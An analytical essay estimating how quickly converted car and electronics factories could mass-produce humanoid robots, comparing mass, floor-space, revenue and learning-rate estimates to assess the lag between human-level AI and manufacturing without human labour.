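# Converting car and electronics factories to robot production, and the case for a lag of a few years after human-level AI

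## The lag, and the argument from existing factories

Factory conversion means switching an existing factory, along with its building, machines, workers and suppliers, to a different product. American car makers did this in the Second World War, when they switched to making tanks and aircraft. Some people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence argue that once AI can do most thinking work, firms could convert car and consumer-electronics plants to make robots, and build hundreds of millions of them within a few years.

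The claim matters because of what it implies about the lag, which is the time between the arrival of human-level AI and manufacturing that runs without human labour. Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all thinking work as well as skilled people. During the lag, an economy may have as many AI engineers and managers as its computers can run, and still need people to assemble products, drive trucks and repair machines. The transition would be very different if the lag lasted thirty years rather than two.

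The argument dates from 2023, when Carl Shulman, a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made it in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Benjamin Todd gave a shorter version in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025).

### Three milestones

Discussions of the lag often conflate three events. The earliest is when the first converted car or phone plant ships robots at a steady rate. One company could do this with one building and parts for a few thousand robots, but that many robots would hardly change the supply of labour.

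Producing hundreds of millions of robots a year would be a much larger milestone. The world builds about 90 million cars a year, by Todd's figure, so this would mean making several robots for every car built today. Billions of people do physical work, and a robot that worked at a person's pace for all 168 hours of the week, without breaking down, would cover about four 40-hour jobs. A few years of production at that rate would therefore create a robot workforce comparable to the human one.

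The lag ends only with the third milestone, manufacturing that needs no human labour. To reach it, robots have to assemble other robots and also load furnaces, change worn tools, clear jams and repair presses, at the suppliers as well as in the final plant. Hundreds of millions of robots could be at work while manufacturing still depended on people for the tasks that are hardest to automate. This last stage might also go quickly, because robots can help build the next round of factories. Shulman expects the robot population to double in a matter of months once robots can do more physical work than people can.

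### How many robots the world builds now

Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as it has computers for, but each robot needs its own motors, gears and battery, which factories have to make. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated world output of five kinds of robot in 2025 and how long each kind's output had recently taken to double.

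| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

The most common kinds of robot could not take over a factory job. Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Robotic arms do work in factories, especially car and electronics plants, but they are usually bolted to one spot and repeat one task, and production of these arms has grown slowly for decades. Humanoids are roughly the size and shape of a person, usually with two arms and two legs. They are the rarest of the five kinds, but they get most of the attention because they could in principle work in places laid out for people.

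Estimates of how rare humanoid robots are vary. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 7,000 sold in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Its tally excludes consumer and military machines. Robots don't need legs to be included, but they must look human-like and operate autonomously in an environment designed for humans. IDC (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 18,000 for the same year.

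The spread is even wider for 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts first-half shipments at more than 22,000. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives IDC's figure for the same period as nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 from China alone, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

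Counterpoint's series is probably the best one to follow, because it is the most up to date, it is close to IDC's, and its 2025 base matches the Epoch AI estimate. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports Counterpoint's latest figures, with more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months. In August, Counterpoint expected the full-year total to pass 50,000. Even the Chinese committee's rate, kept up for a year, would come to about one humanoid for every thousand cars, so the choice of series doesn't matter much.

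Few of these machines do a worker's job. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 percent of them went to entertainment, performance, research and the collection of training data in the first half of 2026, while 13 percent, or fewer than 3,000 robots worldwide, went to manufacturing. Susanne Bieller, the robotics federation's secretary general, told Reuters that car makers, among the main early buyers, were still only testing humanoids, with a few machines in each trial and a few dozen at most.

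Suppose output in 2026 comes to 50,000 humanoids. To reach 300 million a year, production has to double between twelve and thirteen times. At one doubling a year, which Todd notes Tesla's car production beat in many years, that takes until the late 2030s. At the recent pace of one doubling every six months, it takes a little over six years, but Denain and Rivière warn against projecting that pace forward, because fast doubling is easy from a tiny base and most present buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. The argument from existing factories depends instead on how quickly industries that are already enormous could change what they make.

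### Inside a humanoid and inside a car plant

Whether existing factories could switch to making robots depends on how much robots have in common with their current products. Most of the difficulty in building a humanoid robot is in its joints. An actuator moves each joint. It is usually a single unit containing an electric motor, gearing, sensors and control electronics. The motor spins fast but weakly, so it needs a reducer, a precision gearbox that makes the rotation slower and stronger. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and a torque sensor measures how hard the joint is pushing. Some joints, often in the legs, use a screw instead of a rotary gearbox, so that the spinning motor moves a rod in and out.

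A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers, according to Denain and Rivière. The three main types are planetary gearboxes, which carry heavy loads at joints such as the thighs; cycloidal reducers, which are common in the elbows; and strain wave gears, which are compact enough to fit into wrists and fingers. Denain and Rivière's estimates use a low-to-medium-end robot with six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, and their supply figures imply about twelve strain wave gears as well. Makers machine these parts to tolerances of micrometres. The rest of the robot is more ordinary: a frame, a battery, wiring, bearings, cameras, a computer, and small motion-sensing chips that help it balance.

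A car plant usually consists of four shops. In the stamping shop, large presses shape sheet steel or aluminium into doors, roofs and floor panels, using dies that each fit one panel of one model. In the body shop, robotic arms, often several hundred of them, weld the panels into a bare shell. The paint shop cleans the shell, dips it in a rust-proofing bath, sprays it and bakes it in long ovens. People still do most of the work in final assembly, where they fit the wiring, dashboard, glass and seats, and the engine or the battery and motor, as the shell moves down the line. A busy line finishes about one car a minute.

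It can keep that pace because much of the car arrives ready-made. Car makers buy seats, brakes, electronics, wiring and thousands of smaller parts from suppliers, which the industry groups into tiers. Tier 1 firms sell to the final assembler, tier 2 firms sell to tier 1, and so on down to raw materials. For example, a company that sells complete seats to a car maker is in tier 1, the company that makes the motor inside the seat is in tier 2, and the company that makes the copper wire for that motor is in tier 3. A robot maker that buys complete actuators has a similar supply chain, from the actuator firm to the reducer firm to the mill that supplies steel for the gears.

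Cars and humanoids both contain motors, batteries and wiring, but they need different factories. A humanoid has no large pressed-metal shell, so the stamping shop, most of the body shop and the paint shop, which hold much of a car plant's most expensive and least adaptable equipment, would be mostly unused. Final assembly carries over better, as do the building, its power supply and loading docks, and a workforce used to building complicated things at a fixed pace. The precision gear-cutting that a humanoid needs mostly happens outside car plants.

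Cars and humanoid robots may need similar amounts of factory floor per unit. Denain and Rivière estimate that car factories produce about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and that a humanoid factory could produce about 0.09 robots. They base the robot figure on RoboFab, the 70,000-square-foot plant of the American robot maker Agility, and assume it makes 40 percent fewer robots than its target of 10,000 a year. RoboFab currently makes between 150 and 500 a year, less than a tenth of what the estimate assumes, so the comparison applies to a mature robot factory, which nobody has yet run.

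### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Car and consumer-electronics plants have enough capacity to build hundreds of millions of robots a year.
2. Firms can turn that capacity to robots.
3. Doing so takes between a few months and a few years.
4. The supply of parts keeps pace with the converted plants.
5. AI direction, both of the engineering and of the people who do the physical work, shortens whatever delay remains.

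Therefore manufacturing without human labour follows human-level AI after a lag of a few years.

Premises 1 and 2 together determine how much conversion could yield, which is the total capacity of the plants multiplied by the share that is usable for robots. A high estimate of total capacity can obscure a small usable share. Premises 3 and 4 determine how soon that output could arrive. Plants can convert while parts makers expand, so the timing depends on the slower of the two processes. For example, a car plant that is ready in eight months will stand idle if its gearboxes take four years. Premise 5 affects both delays, though not necessarily by the same amount.

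The argument's proponents treat these steps as uncertain. Todd wrote that some other input, such as a particular type of sensor, might become the bottleneck, and that the whole process "could also take much longer". Todd also asked readers who knew manufacturing how feasible the conversion would be.

All five premises assume that AI can control robots well enough for them to be useful at ordinary physical work. That is not true today, when robots, in Todd's comparison, barely have the dexterity of a toddler. In the conversation with Patel, Shulman argues that AI systems with the abilities of human researchers would close this gap by improving the control software themselves, testing it in simulation, and gathering whatever further data they needed by operating many machines at once. He thinks robot hands are expensive partly because manufacturers make so few of them, and that they make so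 few partly because there is no good software to control them. Whether he is right depends on AI rather than on industry. If the assumption holds, the remaining questions are about factories, parts and time.

The argument also assumes that there will be buyers, and this assumption is better supported. Denain and Rivière observe that a machine that could replace a worker at a fraction of the cost would face nearly unlimited demand. Car makers would then have a strong motive to build robots instead of some of their cars. Law and politics could still limit adoption, and Todd mentions a public backlash that might keep robots out of many uses.

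Even if all five premises hold, they lead only to the second milestone, hundreds of millions of robots a year. The lag ends at the third, which requires robots to replace the people who still work in the foundries, machine shops and parts plants of every tier. In Shulman's argument, robots get there by building more robots and more factories. Denain and Rivière mostly set that process aside and assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. They forecast production in the millions of humanoids a year at the end of 2030, even after a surge in demand.

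## From tonnes of cars to numbers of robots

Premise 1 is that existing factories have the capacity to build hundreds of millions of robots a year. For car plants, the usual argument for it divides the mass of all the cars built worldwide in a year by the mass of one robot. This assumes that a factory that can build a tonne of cars could build close to a tonne of robots, and most of the uncertainty in premise 1 comes from that assumption.

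### Shulman's and Todd's estimates

In the interview with Patel, Shulman said that the car industry makes over 60 million cars a year and takes in more than $2 trillion. If it produced a similar mass of robots instead, it could make a billion human-sized ones a year. Shulman gave no weights, but at 1,500 kg a car, 60 million cars weigh 90 billion kg, or 90 kg for each of a billion robots. The arithmetic works if the switch wastes no capacity.

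Shulman also mentioned 10 billion humanoids a year, but for an industry ten times the size of today's car industry and equal to about a third of the current world economy. Some readers have since misreported the figure as an estimate of what today's car plants could make. Nine-tenths of the industry Shulman described does not exist yet, so the figure has no bearing on premise 1.

Todd starts from 90 million cars. The higher number probably includes vans, pickups and trucks, which Shulman's seems to leave out. The calculation then has three steps:

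- 90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year
- 135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot = 1.7 billion robots a year
- 1.7 billion × 50 percent = about 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests that converted plants might get there in under five years.

The 50 percent in the last step is the conversion efficiency, which is the mass of robots a converted factory could produce as a share of the mass it produced before. Todd assumes this figure, and it could be wrong by a factor of ten. The other inputs are fairly reliable. The average car might weigh somewhat more than 1,500 kg, and a useful robot might weigh 60 kg or 100 kg, but such changes would alter the answer by only about a third.

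### Cars people still want, and plants already idle

Not every car plant would switch, because people would still want cars. If fewer were made, their price would rise and some plants would keep making them. When a reader raised this, Todd replied that converting only half the factories would still give half a billion robots a year, and that halving the total hardly matters in an estimate meant to be right to the nearest factor of ten. Without Todd's rounding, the figure is about 420 million, which doesn't change the point.

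An adjustment in the other direction is also needed, because Todd counts the cars that factories build, and many factories could build more. The largest surplus is in China. According to TechCentral's *China's car factories run cold as price war masks deep overcapacity* (2025), which cites the Gasgoo Automotive Research Institute, Chinese plants could make 55.5 million vehicles a year and used 49.5 percent of that capacity in 2024, leaving room for about 28 million more. Internet Info Agency (2026) gives a smaller surplus for 2025, with capacity of 47.5 million and sales of around 35 million.

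Official statistics suggest less spare capacity. Chinese car makers used 70.8 percent of their capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026). Trading Economics' *China Industrial Capacity Usage at Over 2-Year Low* (2026) reports that the rate fell to 66.2 percent in the third quarter, from 73.3 percent a year earlier. These numbers cover only companies above a certain size. A Korea Automobile Research Institute study described by Asia Business Daily (2025) found 72.2 percent utilisation among such companies in 2024, although China's total capacity, 55.07 million vehicles, was twice its domestic sales. Some of the smallest manufacturers use the least of their capacity, so leaving them out overstates the industry's utilisation.

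China built 15.1 million vehicles in the first half of 2026, 4 percent fewer than a year before, according to Internet Info Agency's *Auto Industry Profit Margin Drops to 3.8% in H1 2026* (2026). At that pace, China has idle capacity for 17 to 25 million vehicles a year. If we assume 20 million, then by Todd's method this idle capacity alone could produce about 190 million robots a year without reducing car production.

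Much of this spare capacity is in plants running fewer shifts than they could, so a company would have to move its car production onto fewer sites to empty a building for conversion. This may not be very hard, because the glut is worst in petrol cars, for which Chinese demand has collapsed, as Oman Observer's *China is sending its world-beating auto industry into a tailspin* notes. It would not matter to a robot maker if a plant's engine line was outdated or its paint shop worn out. Owners also have good reason to look for another product, since industry profit margins have fallen to 3.8 percent.

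If half of the world's current car production converted, along with China's idle plants, the combined capacity would be about 65 million cars a year. At Todd's conversion efficiency, that capacity would yield roughly 610 million robots, so the estimate is still in the hundreds of millions.

### How much work goes into a kilogram

Most of a car's mass is quick to shape. A press forms a steel door panel in one stroke, a foundry casts an engine block or motor housing in one pour, and the glass, tyres and seats arrive as large finished pieces. In a humanoid, much of the mass is in the actuators. Their gears need cutting, hardening and grinding, and their motors need winding. Workers or machines then fit bearings and sensors and test each joint. A kilogram of actuator therefore takes far more machine time than a kilogram of door panel.

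A reader whose comment Todd reproduces under the original essay takes this objection furthest. The reader compares the robots to surgical robots and the chambers of chip-making machines, which technicians still build largely by hand and which can cost millions of dollars, and estimates that scaling up from there would take about 20 years. This probably overstates the difficulty, because the reader assumes a machine with 240 separate movements, many more than current humanoids have. But the reader is right that each finished robot needs to be calibrated, which means running and adjusting it until all its joints work accurately together. This takes up space and equipment however light the robot is.

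Robots are easier to build than cars in some ways. Their parts are light, so a plant needs fewer cranes and no giant presses, and a person can carry most components to the line by hand. Nobody has measured how these effects balance out. Converting 65 million cars' worth of plants would yield about 300 million robots a year at a conversion efficiency of 25 percent, about 120 million at 10 percent, and about 60 million at 5 percent. Premise 1 still holds if Todd's 50 percent is halved or even cut fivefold, but not if it is cut tenfold.

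### Other ways to measure the same factories

One way to test the 50 percent figure is to estimate the car industry's robot output from something other than mass and calculate the conversion efficiency this implies. To keep the results comparable, the estimates below all assume that the whole industry converts and that it makes 90 million cars a year beforehand.

**Floor space.** Denain and Rivière estimate that factories produce 0.1 cars or 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year. At those rates, making 90 million cars a year takes about 900 million square feet, and the same space would produce about 80 million robots. That is roughly one robot per car, whereas Todd's method gives more than nine.

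The robot density is based on RoboFab's target output, not its actual output, although Denain and Rivière find a similar density in a factory for four-legged robots. RoboFab's current output works out to between 0.002 and 0.007 robots per square foot. At that density, all the world's car plants together would produce only 2 to 6 million humanoids a year.

Other companies have much more ambitious targets. Walter's *First US Integrated Humanoid Robot Factory To Build 100,000 NEO Robots* describes a 58,000-square-foot plant in California where the robot maker 1X has started production. If that building made all 100,000 robots in one year, it would produce 1.7 per square foot, about twenty times the RoboFab estimate. But the 100,000 figure may well cover more than one year or more than one building.

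**Revenue.** An industry's revenue pays for all the labour, equipment, energy and materials in its supply chain, so it roughly measures the total resources the industry could redirect. Shulman's $2 trillion would pay for 100 million robots at $20,000 each, or 40 million at $50,000. The lower price is the bottom of the $20,000 to $30,000 range that Tesla has stated for its Optimus humanoid, according to Live in the Future. Shulman says some of the nicer industrial robots cost $50,000.

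The $2 trillion revenue figure in this calculation may be too low. China's car industry alone took in 5.19 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Internet Info Agency, or roughly $1.5 trillion at an annual rate, though that total appears to include parts makers as well as car makers, and so counts some parts twice. The robot price may also be too high to use as a measure of industrial effort. An early robot that costs $20,000 to build could sell for $50,000 if it replaced a worker who earns that much in a year, but it would use only $20,000 worth of industrial effort. Doubling the revenue figure, or halving the cost per robot, would raise the range to between 80 and 200 million robots.

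**Motors and joints.** A mid-priced car has several dozen small electric motors for its windows, wipers, mirrors, seats, pumps and fans, and a luxury car can have more than a hundred. A humanoid usually has one motor for each of its 20 to 40 reducers. At 40 motors per car and 30 per robot, the motors in 90 million cars would supply 120 million robots. This is the roughest of the estimates because the number of motors varies so much between models.

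The count is also generous because it treats all motors as equal. A window motor runs for a few minutes a week through a cheap gear, and it doesn't matter if the glass stops a millimetre too low. In a robot's shoulder, an error of a tenth of a degree moves the hand by about a millimetre, and the joint has to stay that accurate under load for thousands of hours. If the count included only gearboxes that accurate and durable, a car would contribute almost nothing.

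Tesla's ambitions are the best support for the tonnage comparison. On an earnings call in January 2026 (transcribed by VectorShift), Elon Musk gave a long-term goal of building a million Optimus robots a year in the part of the Fremont factory that then made the Model S and Model X. Tesla's *Q3 2025 Update* (2025) lists that line's capacity as 100,000 cars a year. The goal is therefore ten robots for each car the line could build. At the same ratio, the world's car plants would produce 900 million robots a year.

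This is close to Todd's result, but the two cars weigh more than two tonnes each, so the conversion efficiency by mass is nearer to a third than a half. On the other hand, the space has to hold more than final assembly. According to 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news service, it also contains dozens of smaller lines that make actuators, batteries and other components, whereas car makers buy many of their components from suppliers. In AllMind's transcript of a later call, Musk says the robot has no existing supply chain, so Tesla has to create one or make the parts itself.

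So far, the million is only a goal. The first robots that met Tesla's standard for mass production came off the line in October 2026, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, but Tesla did not disclose how many and left Optimus capacity blank in its report. The car line was also unusual. In the third quarter of 2025, Tesla built fewer than 12,000 vehicles in the category that includes the Model S and X, and some were Cybertrucks from Texas. A luxury line planned for small volumes probably has more floor space per car than a plant that makes a popular hatchback, so ten robots per car may be too much to expect elsewhere.

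| Measure | Calculation | Robots a year | Implied conversion efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, no losses | 135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg | 1.7 billion | 100% |
| Mass, Todd's estimate | 1.7 billion × 50% | 840 million | 50% |
| Tesla's goal | 90 million cars × 10 | 900 million | 53% |
| Motors | 90 million × 40 ÷ 30 | 120 million | 7% |
| Floor space | 900 million sq ft × 0.09 | 80 million | 5% |
| Revenue | $2 trillion ÷ $20,000–50,000 | 40–100 million | 2–6% |

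### Why the results differ about tenfold

The results fall into two groups, one near a billion and one near a hundred million. Cost per kilogram explains most of the gap. At $2 trillion for 135 billion kg, cars cost about $15 per kilogram. An 80 kg robot at $20,000 to $50,000 costs $250 to $625 per kilogram, or 17 to 42 times as much. Shulman acknowledged the difference, but described the value of cars per kilogram as only "somewhat less than high-end robots". That is fair for industrial arms, many of which weigh several hundred kilograms, but it greatly understates the difference for humanoids at present prices.

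The tonnage comparison holds only if each robot costs no more than about $2,400, which is $2 trillion worth of industrial effort divided by 840 million robots. That is close to what Todd expects robots to cost eventually. In Todd's separate cost estimate, the price falls from $100,000 to $10,000 as output grows a thousandfold. It could then fall by up to another factor of ten because a humanoid contains so much less material than a car, and Todd doubles the result to $2,000 to allow for the difficulty of fine motor control. The two estimates agree, but they describe a mature product already made in enormous numbers. The tonnage comparison applies that product's cost to the first few years of conversion, when robots would still be expensive and hard to build.

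The low figure for floor space has a different cause. A car takes up perhaps 100 square feet, and a standing robot about 5. If robot and car factories make the same number of units per square foot, then either each robot spends much longer in the building than a car does, or most of the robot factory's floor is used for something other than holding robots. Both are likely in a new factory, where people do most of the assembly by hand, machines stand far apart so that engineers can rearrange them, and finished robots wait for calibration and repair. These conditions don't follow from a robot's size, so they need not last.

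### What would close the gap

The cost of a robot has the largest effect. How far it falls depends on the learning rate, the percentage by which cost drops each time output doubles. Todd uses 20 percent, the historical figure for solar panels, and notes that estimates for other industries run from 5 to 40 percent. Todd's starting point is 10,000 robots a year at $100,000 each. From there, if the learning rate is *r*, the cost at an output of *N* robots a year is

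$100,000 × (*N* ÷ 10,000)^−*b*, where *b* = −log₂(1 − *r*).

An industry with the car industry's revenue could make *N* robots, where *N* times this cost equals $2 trillion.

| Learning rate | Robots a year for $2 trillion | Cost of each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 million | $54,000 |
| 10% | 78 million | $26,000 |
| 15% | 205 million | $9,700 |
| 20% | 740 million | $2,700 |

At a learning rate of 20 percent, the revenue measure comes out near Todd's estimate from mass. At 10 percent, the result stays below 100 million. Premise 1 is therefore quite sensitive to the learning rate, which nobody can yet measure well for humanoids because manufacturers have made so few. Solar panels may also be too optimistic a precedent. A panel is flat and uniform and has no moving parts, whereas 易 reports Musk saying that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that output will depend on whichever is in shortest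 supply.

Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, which relies on Todd's estimates of how fast robot production could grow, cites a Goldman Sachs finding that robot costs have recently fallen by 40 percent a year, against an earlier forecast of 15 to 20 percent. At the faster rate, the cost of a $20,000 robot would fall to $2,400 in a little over four years, compared with 10 to 13 years at the forecast rates. Shulman also argues that AI would remove much of the wage bill, because employers pay mostly for skill and education and little for the physical motions. If so, costs could fall without any change to the robot itself.

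Denser production lines would help too. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Tesla's long-term plan is to build 10 million robots a year at its second robot plant, in Texas. Denain and Rivière calculate that 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or some 20 facilities the size of Tesla's existing Texas factory. If the new plant is about as large as one of those, Tesla is counting on roughly twenty times as many robots per square foot as Denain and Rivière assume, which is about what 1X's target would imply. At that density, the world's car plants would have enough floor space to build well over a billion robots a year, but no humanoid factory has come close to it.

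Simpler designs would reduce the number of joints. Shulman points out that robots don't always need legs, since wheels work well in many places. A wheeled base would eliminate the joints that carry the heaviest loads. Denain and Rivière note that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require fully dexterous hands, and that the AI company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. These changes might halve the work needed to build a robot, which is far short of a factor of ten. Some makers are instead making their designs more complex. If the industry adopted hands as complex as those Tesla is developing, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Robots meant to take over all factory work, including awkward repairs, may need such hands.

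### Matching the measure to the stage of production

Each measure is most useful at a different level of output. Floor space is a reasonable guide for the first converted plants, because they would mostly be assembly halls with immature lines, like RoboFab. Space would be plentiful at that stage. Building 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, about an eighth of what the world's car plants occupy. At the same density as other car plants, China's idle capacity takes up about 200 million square feet, enough for about 18 million robots a year. The world could therefore multiply its present humanoid output several hundred times without making fewer cars, if it had the parts. Reducers in particular would run short well before floor space did.

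Between tens of millions and hundreds of millions of robots a year, the revenue measure becomes more informative. Robot production would then compete with car production for electronics, machine tools, skilled workers and buildings, and output would depend on how much of these each robot used. The learning rate matters most at this scale. It also affects the timing, because costs fall only as output doubles. To reach hundreds of millions of robots within a few years, all the remaining doublings would have to happen in the same period as the factory conversion.

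Estimating robot output from the tonnage of cars makes sense for the last stage, when robots have become an ordinary product with settled designs and cheap parts. By then materials may be a large part of the cost, and the tonnage gives a sensible upper limit on the number of robots. A shortage of bulk metal is also unlikely to stop the expansion, because a billion 80 kg robots would weigh 80 billion kg, less than the cars the world already makes each year.

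The Fremont line will offer an early check on these estimates. Once production has ramped up, steady output of around 90,000 robots a year would match the floor-space estimate of about one robot per car, while a million a year would match the tonnage comparison. Musk said in October that a rate of 20,000 robots a week, or a million a year, was at least another year away. In December he expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). On that schedule, there will not be a full year's output to compare with the old car line before the end of 2028.

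## What consumer-electronics factories could contribute

Under the tonnage comparison, phone and laptop factories could make very few robots, because their products weigh so little. IDC (2026) counted 1.26 billion smartphones shipped in 2025. At about 0.2 kg each, they weighed 250 million kg in total, as much as 3 million robots of 80 kg each. The same calculation for cars gives 1.7 billion robots.

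Computers are heavier, but the world makes fewer of them. The research firm Omdia counted 278.7 million in 2025, including 219.7 million notebooks, according to ICTbusiness' *Global Smartphone Market Grew 2 Percent in 2025*. At 1.6 kg per notebook and 7 kg per desktop, computers bring the total to about 13 million robots, still less than 1 percent of the figure for cars. Tablets, watches and headphones would hardly change this.

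A robot's head, hands and circuit boards have more in common with a phone than with a car. Electronics plants also make products by the hundred million, work with small parts that have to fit very precisely, and change products about once a year.

### Counting units instead of kilograms

The estimates below use round numbers. They assume that a phone has four cameras, two circuit boards and one vibration motor, and that a computer has one main board. They also assume that a humanoid has eight cameras, 30 motors and 40 boards, most of which control one joint each. Each row assumes that the whole industry switches to robots.

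| Measure | Calculation | Robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of phones | 250 million kg ÷ 80 kg | 3 million |
| Mass of phones and computers | 1 billion kg ÷ 80 kg | 13 million |
| Revenue | $730 billion ÷ $20,000–50,000 | 15–36 million |
| Small motors | 1.26 billion ÷ 30 | 42 million |
| Circuit boards | 2.8 billion ÷ 40 | 70 million |
| Phone cameras | 5 billion ÷ 8 | 630 million |

The results differ by a factor of 200. The camera figure shows only that cameras will not run short. The motor figure is close to meaningless, because a phone's vibration motor weighs about a gram and could not lift even a robot's finger joint. The board figure may be too low, since a phone board holds far more components than a motor controller does.

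Revenue is the best guide to what these factories could contribute. At $400 a phone and $800 a computer, electronics revenue is more than a third of Shulman's $2 trillion for cars. But a large part of it pays for chips, software and the brands' profits, which would not help build robots. A realistic figure is therefore probably towards the bottom of the 15 to 36 million range, or below it.

Some of this capacity is already going idle. Phone shipments fell 22 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to 255.3 million, mainly because data centres are buying up memory chips, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that IDC expects phone shipments of 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, and PC shipments of 255 million in 2026 and 227 million in 2027. On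 that forecast, the industry would make about 300 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025. At two boards per phone, the idle lines could make about 600 million boards a year, enough for 15 million robots.

IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, which accounts for more than the whole decline in phone shipments. Most of the idle lines will therefore be ones that made cheap phones. Their owners have good reason to look for other work, but they may have less experience with precise metalwork than the companies that build expensive phones.

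### Phones and cars per square foot

Phone factories also look productive for their size. Foxconn, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that assembles most iPhones, has its largest iPhone site in Zhengzhou, China. Press reports from 2016 said the site covered 2.2 square miles and made 500,000 phones a day at its peak. If it kept up that rate for 300 days a year, it would make about 2.4 phones per square foot annually, compared with Denain and Rivière's estimate of 0.1 cars per square foot for car plants.

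That comparison is weak because it relies on a single site and on a rate that Foxconn reaches for only a few months a year. The campus area includes roads and dormitories but excludes upper floors and the plants elsewhere that make the screens, chips and cameras. If the same density held across the industry, phone assembly would occupy about 525 million square feet. At Denain and Rivière's 0.09 humanoids per square foot, that space could produce 47 million robots a year, but the true figure could easily be half or double that.

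A phone plant makes more units per square foot than a car plant, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to make more robots per square foot, because its output weighs much less. Per square foot, the phone plant makes 2.4 phones, which weigh half a kilogram, and the car plant makes a tenth of a car, which weighs 150 kg. Denain and Rivière's robot density works out to 7 kg per square foot, which is between the two.

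Two newer plants allow a better estimate of how many robots a factory can make for its size. The robot maker UBTECH opened a 14,000-square-metre factory in Liuzhou in September 2026, with a capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). That is 0.07 robots per square foot a year. But at one robot every ten minutes, the line needs only about 1,700 hours to make 10,000, which is roughly one shift a day. Running around the clock, it could make about 50,000 a year, or 0.35 per square foot.

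The other plant belongs to Lens Technology, a Chinese company best known for the glass on expensive phones. Its *2025 Annual Report* gives a designed capacity of 500,000 robots a year in a plant of about 189,000 square metres, or 0.25 robots a year per square foot. That total includes robot dogs, which are smaller and have fewer joints. Both companies' figures are plans, so they are better evidence of how engineers lay out a robot factory than of how many robots it will make.

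### What the yearly product change shows

Phone makers replace their main models about once a year, which is the best evidence that electronics plants can retool quickly. In the months before a launch, engineers build several rounds of test units, first to check the design and then to confirm that the line can build it at full speed. Contractors then go from pilot runs to hundreds of thousands of phones a day in a couple of months.

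Much of the plant stays the same from one model to the next. Engineers replace the fixtures that hold each part, rewrite the cutting and test programs, and add some new machines. The product is still a thin slab with a screen, a battery and a circuit board, and most suppliers have known for a year or more what they must deliver. The yearly change shows that a line for small parts can switch within weeks or months once the design is finished and the suppliers are ready. It is much weaker evidence that a line could switch as quickly to a legged robot weighing 400 times as much.

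The flexibility also depends on people. Contractors hire tens of thousands of temporary workers before each launch, because a new worker can learn to place a cable or drive a screw in a few days, while engineers would need months to build a machine for the same step. Hiring this way would help get robots into production quickly. But the plants that adapt fastest today rely heavily on human labour, and the lag lasts until robots can do that work too.

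### What carries over to robots

Board assembly needs the least change. One machine prints solder paste onto a bare board, others place tens of thousands of components an hour, and an oven melts the solder. To make motor controllers instead of phone boards, technicians load a different program, a new stencil and new reels of parts. Camera lines, which align each lens with its sensor to within micrometres, could supply robots with much the same modules they make now.

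Phone factories also have a very large number of computer-controlled metal-cutting machines, because many phone frames are cut from a block or strip of aluminium. LY iTech, another Chinese phone supplier, has more than 20,000 of these machines, according to Gasgoo's *Partnering with AgiBot, LY iTech Rolls Off 200 General-Purpose Humanoid Robots*. If the frame and joint housings of one robot take 30 hours to cut, and each machine runs for 6,000 hours a year, this one company could cut the metal for 4 million robots a year. However, the machines suit small aluminium parts. Longer parts such as thighs may not fit, and precision steel gears need hardening and grinding on different equipment.

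The skills used for small motors and mechanisms carry over best to robot hands. LY iTech makes more than 100 sets of hands a day, or at least 30,000 over 300 working days. That is enough for more than half of the humanoids in Counterpoint's forecast for global shipments in 2026. Phone contractors also have test stations that check every unit automatically, and they could do the same for a robot's boards, sensors and fingers.

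Lens Technology's product list follows this pattern. The company reports stable mass production of robot heads, which contain a lot of glass, cameras and electronics. It also supplies metal structural parts, force sensors, hands and complete joints. But its development plan still lists breakthroughs in joints that produce high torque for their weight as a goal, and a robot needs such joints in its hips and knees. Phone plants also have little experience with large castings, so torsos and pelvises would probably come from companies that already make parts for cars or machinery.

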